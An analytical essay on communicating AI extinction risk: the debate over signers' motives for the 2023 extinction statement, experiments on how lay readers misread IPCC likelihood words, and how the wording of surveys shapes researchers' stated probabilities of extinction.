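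Price's main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was closer to 1 in 100. Price wants a stricter standard than either for a danger to eight billion people. He suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk. At that level, the expected loss from AI would be 800 lives.

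It's an upper bound because an airliner carries far fewer than eight billion people. If a serious accident kills 100, the chance of extinction would have to be below about one in 800 trillion to keep the expected deaths as low as on a single flight. Nobody could show a risk that low for AI, or for much else. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger with no weapon who talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can always promise more. Price grants that the worry is reasonable, but replies that it doesn't arise here, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Where it does arise, he would rely on the judgement of the experts who raise the concern.

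I find this convincing against Nature's editors, and against anyone who would drop the subject because they can't see how extinction would happen. Price claims only that dismissing extinction takes far more certainty than the critics have, not that it is likely. He says much less about what to do next. Paying attention to the risk requires little sacrifice, but some remedies would require much more. Ng expects AI to save lives through better healthcare and safer cars, so a long halt to its development might also lead to deaths. Justifying a halt would therefore take a higher probability of extinction than justifying a research budget.

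The argument also depends on both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and the 2023 statement gives only the second. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is a warning from engineers about a plausible danger or a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by threatening an enormous but very unlikely harm. To decide, the reader needs some view of the people who signed it.

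### Who gains from the warning?

Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks are relevant to the credibility of the advice. Such attacks are usually relevant when the advice consists of one sentence and a list of names.

Some critics thought the signers were advertising. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the company heads to someone shouting "hold me back!" and called it bluffing, though he also said most of them meant well. According to Columbia Journalism Review, people on different sides of the debate thought industry leaders were trying to sound both all-powerful and responsible.

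Other critics saw a bid for favourable rules. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". In The Conversation, Michael Timothy Bennett noted that many of those calling for regulation had ties to established AI companies, whose rivals could copy their methods from published research. But the sentence proposes no rules, and Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that this was its attraction, because company heads could make their technology sound powerful without committing themselves to anything that might restrict them later. Altman's conduct elsewhere is consistent with both suspicions, though it doesn't show why he signed. He called for licences, but he also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's draft AI law before backing down, as DW reported.

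Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the fullest recent version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in AI. He begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research into the harm their products did. He argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control their creations. As evidence, he cites American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, he writes, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 22 words in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary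 rules drawn up by the American companies. Within months, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

The sequence fits his theory, but it fits others too. ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and a politician can want lighter rules to promote economic growth without considering extinction at all. Kayser-Bril also attributes the statement to "the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic", which leaves out nearly everyone who signed it. His theory does little to explain why Bill McKibben, who does not sell AI, signed. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

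Kayser-Bril's comparison with other industries also fits awkwardly with his argument. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, presumably because admitting it was bad for business. Either admitting such a risk is not bad for business in AI, or some of the executives believed what they signed. His colleagues Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more moderate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they write that they take long-term risks seriously too, and they object to both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism.

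By autumn 2026, some critics had stopped accusing anyone of lying. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he wrote that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with your emails. Seymour likewise accepted that Coxon spoke in good faith. This criticism is harder to refute than Baker's, because proof of sincerity doesn't answer it. It also establishes less, since a warning can help to sell a product and still be true.

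In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should try to stop every other lab as well, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. Seymour describes the companies' answer, which is that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. A person can sincerely believe this, even if it may be a bad reason to build something dangerous.

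Katja Grace, who has worked on AI risk for many years, answered the claim that company heads invented the danger. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she recalls staying in part of California in 2009 with some of the twenty or so people there who were already worried. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. Her history shows that the idea came before these companies, but one of her readers replied that this doesn't settle whether executives now use it because it suits them.

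Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warned of the danger before any of these companies existed, consider the dispute beside the point. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an executive's motives can help people judge how far to trust the executive, but not how a very capable machine would behave. They also think the companies more often play down the danger. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he spoke to Congress in May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement, he discussed privacy, disinformation and jobs but did not mention extinction, even though the hearing offered him a very large audience if he wanted to use extinction as a sales pitch.

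Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to ignore the press releases and examine the arguments about AI. That is good advice for people with time to read their book, but those who have seen only the 22-word warning have no arguments to examine and will keep judging it by who signed it.

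## How do lay readers understand the wording of climate reports?

The drafters of the 22-word statement avoided a dispute about the size of the risk by leaving the size out. Climate scientists face the same kind of dispute in every report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body in which thousands of volunteer scientists review climate research for governments. Since 2001 its authors have handled such disputes with calibrated language, which means likelihood words with fixed numerical ranges assigned by an institution. Psychologists have been testing how lay readers understand those words for more than twenty years.

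### The likelihood scale

A word or phrase for a likelihood, such as "unlikely", is a verbal probability. The IPCC's scale has seven main ones and three extras, which Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, list with these ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (extra) | 95–100% |
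| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (extra) | 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (extra) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, give two reasons for choosing words over numbers. First, experts who can't agree on a figure may still agree on a word. If one author thinks a finding is 91% likely and another thinks it is 98% likely, both can accept "very likely", and without such a word they might have left the finding out. Second, many people feel they understand words better, especially for events that can happen only once. A traveller can think of a 5% chance of malaria as five travellers in every hundred catching it, but a risk to the West Antarctic Ice Sheet can't be thought of this way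 because there is only one.

In the IPCC's 2001 report, the probability ranges for these terms did not overlap, and "likely" meant 66–90%. Under later guidance it covers everything from 66% to 100%, so a finding that is 97% certain is "likely" as well as "very likely". In ordinary speech, if your doctor calls a full recovery "likely", you infer that she isn't confident enough to say "very likely". The IPCC's definition rules out that inference, but only for readers who know the definition. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspected that most people would find the overlap confusing, though they had no data on it.

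Readers who learn the IPCC's scale of probability words can't safely apply it to other organizations' reports. NATO, for example, defines "likely" as 60% to 90%, according to Teigen (2022) in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Teigen also points out that IPCC authors keep using "can" and "could", which are not on the scale and have no assigned range.

### Hearing "very likely" as 62%

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to show what probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind, and then the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, another could click to open the IPCC's table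 defining the likelihood words, and two more saw a numerical range beside every likelihood word.

Among the volunteers who saw only the sentences, 3% gave "very likely" a range entirely above 90%, as the IPCC intended, and nearly a third gave it a range entirely below 90%. The 3% rose to 6% among volunteers who could open the table. This test is strict, since a volunteer who answered "85% to 95%" would fail it, but the best guesses were also low. Dialogue Earth reported that three-quarters of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 90%, and *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, quotes a passage of the study saying that a quarter put it below 70%. About half gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above the IPCC's limit of 10%.

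Psychologists call this regressive interpretation, meaning that readers take high probabilities to be lower, and low ones to be higher, than the writer intended. Budescu and his colleagues found it again in 2012 in a nationally representative sample of Americans. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the test on 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, the public's readings were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

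Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* gives the average readings for the two more extreme phrases. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) quotes the readings for the other two from the 2012 study, which is probably also the source of the first pair.

| Phrase | What the IPCC means | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 62% |
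| Likely | Over 66% | 54% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 44% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 41% |

The IPCC uses "very unlikely" and "very likely" for probabilities at least 80 percentage points apart, but readers put them only 21 points apart. They put "unlikely" and "very unlikely" only three points apart.

In 2007 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases from human activity were "very likely" the cause of most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. It used "very likely" to mean that the chance of being wrong was at most 10%. A reader who takes the phrase to mean a 62% chance of being right thinks the chance of being wrong is 38%, almost four times as high. A person could reasonably support expensive policies if the chance of error were 10% but want more research if it were 38%.

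Averages somewhat exaggerate how badly readers misunderstand "very likely". The IPCC uses the phrase for probabilities of 90–100%, so every wrong answer falls below the range and pulls the average down. If nine readers answer 95% and a tenth misreads the sentence and answers 5%, the average is 86%, which is outside the IPCC's range even though nine out of ten understood. But this effect can't fully explain the low averages, because three-quarters of the 2009 volunteers answered below 90%.

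The wording of the test sentences probably caused some of the misreading. The researchers rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences so that each phrase appeared equally often, and volunteers had to judge statements such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Anyone who loses track of one of the two negatives will answer at the wrong end of the scale. Results are better with plainer sentences. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports that British adults who were asked about short climate forecasts read "unlikely" as 19% on average, with 93% of the answers within the IPCC's range. Wintle and colleagues, who used sentences from intelligence reports, got averages of 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely", but still found regressive readings of the most extreme phrases. The evidence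 for regressive interpretation is therefore strong for phrases like "very likely" and "almost certainly", and weaker for plain "likely" and "unlikely".

Readers' own opinions can also affect how they interpret a vague word. In the 2012 study, people's interpretations of the IPCC's sentences varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. A person who doubts that humans are warming the planet can interpret "very likely" as 60% without feeling they have contradicted anyone. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota looked for the same pattern in an American and a British sample and did not find it, so the pattern may depend on the sentences used or on who takes part.

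### Hurricanes, snow flurries and avalanches

Patt and Schrag suspected that people also adjust a likelihood word according to how bad the event would be. They gave 152 science students at Boston University one of four versions of a short survey. Half the students played a television weather forecaster and chose one of the IPCC's phrases to describe a 10% chance of either a hurricane striking near Boston or a few early snow flurries. Those describing the hurricane tended to choose stronger words. The other students played viewers, who heard that the hurricane or the snow was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a numerical range. The most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

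In the severity effect, the harm an event would do changes both the likelihood word a speaker picks and the probability a listener infers from it. In conversation, the two changes can cancel out. If a forecaster thinks a hurricane has a 10% chance of striking, she exaggerates a little because it is dangerous, but viewers expect this, adjust for it, and end up near 10%. The IPCC's fixed scale prevents the exaggeration, but readers may still adjust for it and so underestimate the worst dangers.

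Patt and Schrag used invented figures to illustrate the cost of misjudging these probabilities. Suppose the hurricane would do $10 million of damage and the snow $10,000, each with a 10% chance. The expected losses are $1 million and $1,000. If people hear 5% for the hurricane and 15% for the snow, they will expect to lose $500,000 and $1,500. The two errors in probability are the same size in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out because the hurricane would do far more damage, so people prepare for about half the total loss they should expect.

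A simpler explanation for the students' answers may be that hurricanes seldom reach Boston. Patt and Schrag describe an earlier experiment by Elke Weber and Denis Hilton, in which people judged what a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance". They gave lower probabilities for cancer than for warts, apparently because they assumed that serious diseases are rarer. When the researchers told them that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity up to a point, then fell for life-threatening illnesses. That fall is hard to explain by rarity, but the rise shows that greater severity doesn't always lower estimates.

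Listeners can also correct for understatement. Teigen describes doctors who call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients who often see through the politeness. So a reader may take the same grave word as too strong if the speaker seems to be raising an alarm, or too weak if the speaker seems to be breaking bad news gently. People who sign a public warning will usually seem to be raising an alarm. Russell softened his text between the radio talk and the Manifesto, but readers who expected a campaigner against the bomb to exaggerate would have discounted the softer version too.

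For a disaster that is severe but improbable, regressive interpretation makes "very unlikely" sound more probable than the writer meant, while discounting makes it sound less probable. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger for a danger as extreme as human extinction, but they do suggest that most readers will miss a careful distinction between "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

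Experts also disagree about what the words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely". Nineteen of the country's 24 active forecasters gave valid answers, which ranged from 8 to 64. Ten of them said 50 or fewer. All had specialist training and at least five years' experience.

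The skiers and climbers who use the forecasts gave an average answer of 50 slopes to the same question, and the forecasters averaged 48. Although the averages were close, the public's individual answers covered nearly the whole scale, so a forecaster who means 8 slopes may be writing for a climber who understands 90, without either of them finding out. Psychologists call this an illusion of communication.

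The forecaster who answered 8 may have been the most realistic about the slopes. The official danger scale says "triggering is likely" for days of high danger, but a risk analysis cited by Ebert and colleagues puts the chance of triggering an avalanche on such a day at 10% at most. Some forecasters seem to call that "likely" because 10% is a high chance for something that can kill you, much as the students did with the hurricane. Specialists in any rare and deadly danger could pick up the same habit. Readers outside the field, unaware of it, would take "likely" to mean a chance of more than half.

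### A range in brackets

The most reliable way to reduce misreading is to print the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (90–100%)". In the 2012 study, 21% of people's best estimates fell within the IPCC's range when they saw only the words. The figure was 19% when they also had the IPCC's table, so the table didn't help, and 30% when the range was printed beside the word. In the 2014 study, it was 27% with a link to the table and 40% with the range in the sentence, which also made interpretations more similar across languages. Budescu and colleagues found in 2012 that the added numbers helped people whatever their political and environmental views.

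After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Senate committee found that intelligence agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties behind their judgements on Iraq's weapons (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*). American analysts now have a likelihood scale much like the IPCC's, except that its ranges don't overlap. On this scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%.

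Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting that scale to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writer meant. The researchers calculated how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If someone takes it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points (5–15%) of the 19 they cover together (1–20%), an overlap of 53%.

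| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the table of ranges | 39% | 64% |
| A pop-up range when the mouse was over the word | 40% | 65% |
| The range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up did little because people rarely used them. Only 47% of those with the link opened the table, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. Those who opened it still reached an overlap of only 44%. The participants had volunteered for a study about the meaning of the words, and people skimming the news are even less likely to look up a definition, so writers who want readers to have the number need to put it in the sentence.

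The way a numerical range is written also affects how people interpret it. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's estimates were pulled less toward the middle of the probability scale when they saw both ends of a range, as in "0–33%", than when they saw "<33%". Most people have to stop and think about what "<33%" includes, and some may anchor on the 33.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, proposes that the panel put a numerical range beside every likelihood word, stop the ranges overlapping, and redraw them to fit what the public already understands by the words. When Budescu and his colleagues rescored British and Australian answers against ranges derived from American usage, about 40% were consistent with those ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This is partly because the new ranges for the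 extreme phrases are wider, so more answers fall inside them. Wider ranges also give readers less information. If "very likely" came to mean anything over 75%, more people would understand it correctly, but the IPCC would need another phrase for findings that are 95% certain, and readers would probably take that phrase, too, as closer to 50% than intended.

Professionals often resist adding numbers to likelihood words, because a percentage can look like a measurement. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, put scores out of ten beside its likelihood words. The analysts disliked the practice at first but got used to it. The head of the trial thought it made people pay more attention to the judgements.

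IPCC authors can add a numerical range in brackets after a likelihood word because they have already agreed on the word, and the word has a set range. This would be harder for the signers of the 2023 statement, who had not agreed on a word or a range.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw readers' attention to different things. Most people would put the probability of failure at around 20% whether they read "it is unlikely that the dam will fail" or "there is a small chance that the dam will fail". But someone who has to continue the first sentence with "because" will probably mention the thickness of the wall, while someone who continues the second will probably mention a crack. Psychologists call phrases like "it is unlikely" negative and phrases like "there is a small chance" positive. All of the IPCC's standard phrases for probabilities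 below a third are negative.

Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota tested whether this affects decisions. They had 55 people play a landslide expert who reads a forecast and decides whether to evacuate an area. Some forecasts used phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "about as likely as not", and others used positive equivalents such as "a very small probability". Players earned 20 points for evacuating before a landslide, and lost 5 for evacuating needlessly and 50 for leaving people in the path of a landslide.

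At every level of probability, players evacuated more often after the positive wording. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% after the negative wording, but they ordered needless evacuations in 31% rather than 17%. They made more mistakes in total after the positive wording but still scored more points, because needless evacuations lost them fewer points than failures to evacuate. Players thought the negative forecasts more useful, but had more trust in forecasters who used the positive wording and blamed them less when a decision went wrong.

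The positive wording led to better scores because of how the researchers had set the points. With a landslide probability of *p*, evacuating earns 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average and staying earns −50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 7%, so evacuating is the better choice at any higher probability. If a needless evacuation lost 30 points instead of 5, the break-even probability would be 30%, and players who evacuated at every "very small probability", when landslides followed only 10% of the time, would have done badly. The experiment shows that positive wording makes people more cautious. Whether they should be depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and people disagree about that for AI and climate change.

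In 2025 experiments with a total of 4,150 people, Juanchich and colleagues found that negative wording also affects what readers believe about the experts. They asked participants to imagine a television discussion in which a climate scientist said a temperature rise of 3°C was "unlikely". In one experiment, 48% thought the scientist was disagreeing with the others in the discussion. When the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of the same rise, only 22% thought so.

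People often say "unlikely" to contradict someone. If you think the chance of rain is 30%, you might tell a friend who says it will probably rain that rain is unlikely, but tell a friend who says it certainly won't that there is a chance. In one study, researchers gave participants a graph of projected sea levels and asked them to complete a sentence about how far the sea might rise. Of those whose sentence began "It is unlikely", 60% chose a figure that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% of those whose sentence began "There is a small possibility". Many readers apparently take "unlikely" to mean that the evidence doesn't support an outcome at all.

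A further experiment tested four wordings of the same IPCC projection on 802 British adults, who estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 for "It is unlikely global warming will reach 3°C", 59 for the positive phrase "a small probability", and 62 for "a 10–33% probability", so the numerical wording did as well as the positive phrase. Reversing the sentence to "It is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C" did not raise the estimate, which averaged 40.

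Some participants may have thought the scientists were wrong. In the last experiment, the wording made the most difference when the projected warming was lower than people expected. Someone who expects more than 2°C of warming and reads that this is "unlikely" may conclude that few scientists would agree. The effect on worry was also inconsistent. The four versions of the 3°C projection worried people equally, but in the last experiment "a small probability" worried them more than "unlikely" did. Writers can't assume that positive wording will always worry people more than negative wording.

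This leaves writers of warnings with no neutral option. "Extinction is unlikely" and "there is a small chance of extinction" may express the same estimate, but the first draws attention to survival and the second to extinction. Teigen suggests that writers who want balance may have to use both directions, as in "there is a 10% chance that the dam will fail this spring, so it will probably hold". The 22-word statement uses only one direction. Teigen counts "a risk", "a hope" and "a chance" as verbal probabilities, and all three draw attention to the event happening without indicating how probable it is.

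### "Mitigation" and other jargon

Readers can also have trouble with the words around the likelihood phrase. Some sentences in the 2009 study were about "anthropogenic forcing", the influence of human activity on the climate, and one was about the "meridional overturning circulation", a system of ocean currents. Volunteers who didn't understand what a sentence was predicting could hardly judge how likely it was, and may have chosen a number near the middle. In the experiment on the 3°C projection, Juanchich and colleagues found that 76% of participants had never heard of the IPCC, so few of them were probably familiar with its vocabulary.

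Climate specialists use "mitigation" to mean efforts to limit climate change, mainly by cutting emissions, as opposed to adapting to its effects.

"Mitigating" is also the first word of the 2023 statement, where it has only its everyday meaning. "Reducing" is more familiar, means nearly the same, and would have kept the statement at 22 words. Readers who don't know "mitigating" can guess from the rest of the sentence that it means doing something about the risk. But some may guess that it means eliminating the risk, which is a stronger demand than the signers made.

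## What happens when extinction risk is given as a number?

Readers of climate and intelligence reports understood the writers better when they saw a numerical range in brackets beside each likelihood word. Signers of an extinction warning could likewise write "the risk of extinction, which we put at 5%". Readers could then no longer differ over whether "the risk" meant a remote chance or a probable one. But the number would have to express what the signers believe, and the beliefs people state about extinction depend heavily on how they are asked.

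### One in 20, or one in 15 million

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 forecasters included experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Few forecasters changed their minds during months of discussion, although the Institute paid for successful persuasion.

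The Institute also asked 912 college graduates to estimate extinction risk as a percentage. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a person (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

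| By 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The last column comes from dividing the odds. For example, 15 million divided by 20 is 750,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% (1 in 20) chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530, roughly the number of people on a full jumbo jet.

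The Institute changed the answer format from percentages to odds and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change affected the answers. Someone who has just read the figure for lightning may feel that human extinction must be rarer still. The format may also have mattered, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in exam marks and election forecasts, and see long odds in lotteries. A person who wants to say "very unlikely, but possible" might write 5% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. The odds question also came later, when people had already thought about the subject once.

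Separating these effects would take at least four groups, with percentages and odds each tested with and without the examples. A commenter on the Institute's announcement suggested a similar test. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in odds after seeing more common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die or a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause.

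The lower figure may be no better considered than the higher one, even though people had something to compare it with. It makes extinction by 2100 fifty times less likely than the lifetime risk of death by lightning, and few respondents can have had grounds for that either. The ranking of the dangers changed less between the two formats than their estimated size did. AI accounted for roughly two-fifths of the total risk when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds.

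An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had views on extinction already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If a change of format cut the experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% for extinction from AI would become 1 in 33,000.

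Nobody seems to have settled this. The Institute planned to measure how reliably forecasters handle small probabilities and to look for better ways of asking for them, and commenters discussed that plan under *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, still knew of only one experiment that had produced the effect. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) point out that the probabilities people give for future events in surveys have some predictive value, despite known biases. Researchers can check those answers against what later happens, but they can't do that with extinction.

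### How AI Impacts asks AI researchers

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, which surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the period they specified. Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, on the assumption that machines will one day outperform humans at every task.

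| What the researchers estimated | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome from human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects "(e.g. human extinction)", if such machines are built | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so chance could explain one such gap, but the same gap appeared in the 2022 survey. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" also presupposes the inability, so a researcher may take it as given and estimate only what would follow from it.

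AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also reports a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, but notes that a different team got 2% from a similar question.

A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered the first version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have the same median and mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, and its readers could not tell from the story that a sizeable minority had given far higher numbers.

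### "How much should we worry?"

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He especially objected to questions that told respondents to assume machines better than humans at everything, because not every researcher expects anyone to build them. He thought almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

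Anyone who repeats such an answer without its condition overstates the risk, and a reader of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto could easily make the same mistake. But this criticism applies only to the fourth question in the table, because the other three mention only future AI. The medians for those three are no lower.

Dietterich also thought that the surveyors should have been doing a careful risk analysis instead of asking "How much should we worry?", and that most respondents weren't doing one either. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

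Grace answered most of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% of the researchers her team contacted took the 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans, so worried volunteers can't have produced that figure.

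That is a good answer to Mitchell, but it is less reassuring about the format, since people who have hardly thought about a question are especially likely to write 5% when they mean "small". Grace argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as rough versions of a tiny number, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These points make it implausible that the percentage format explains the whole distribution. Some respondents who wrote 5% may still have meant a much smaller number, and correcting enough of those answers would lower the median.

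Grace and Dietterich disagree less than they seem to about how to use the results. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and would rather people respond with more analysis than act on the exact numbers. She finds the surveys useful because they refute the idea that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. A median of 2% would have refuted that idea nearly as well as 5%.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without asking them for a number. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that an existential threat was not their main worry. Grace says that only 4% of the researchers the team contacted replied. But even a perfect sample would not contradict her survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation,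 which is already here.

### Half of AI researchers

In March 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said in a talk that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. Later that month they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that more than 700 researchers had taken a survey and half of them had put the risk at 10% or more.

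The phrase "half of AI researchers" comes from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Its 738 respondents had all published at one of two conferences. The median of 10% came from the version of the question about human inability to control AI, which only 162 of them answered, so "half" means about 81 people.

The speakers picked the question wording with the highest median, which is a bigger problem than the small number of respondents. Had they used the broader question in the same survey, they would have had to say that half of researchers see at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts chose the 162 respondents at random from the people who took the survey, so the sampling error is only about eight percentage points either way.

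Harris and Raskin also left out a different part of the question in each retelling. In the talk, they kept the cause, loss of control, but dropped "severe disempowerment", so every respondent seemed to be predicting that people would die out. In the newspaper, they kept disempowerment but dropped the cause. Grace concedes that extinction and severe disempowerment may differ greatly. Some respondents wrote in the comment boxes about dangers other than extinction, and she warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

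In the larger survey of 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, depending on the wording, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes. So "half" is right for one of the four wordings, and "about two in five" fits the other three. The passage that IFLScience quotes from the study has "greater than 10 percent" rather than "at least", which can't be correct. The highest median was 10%, so no more than half of the answers can be above 10%, and the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%.

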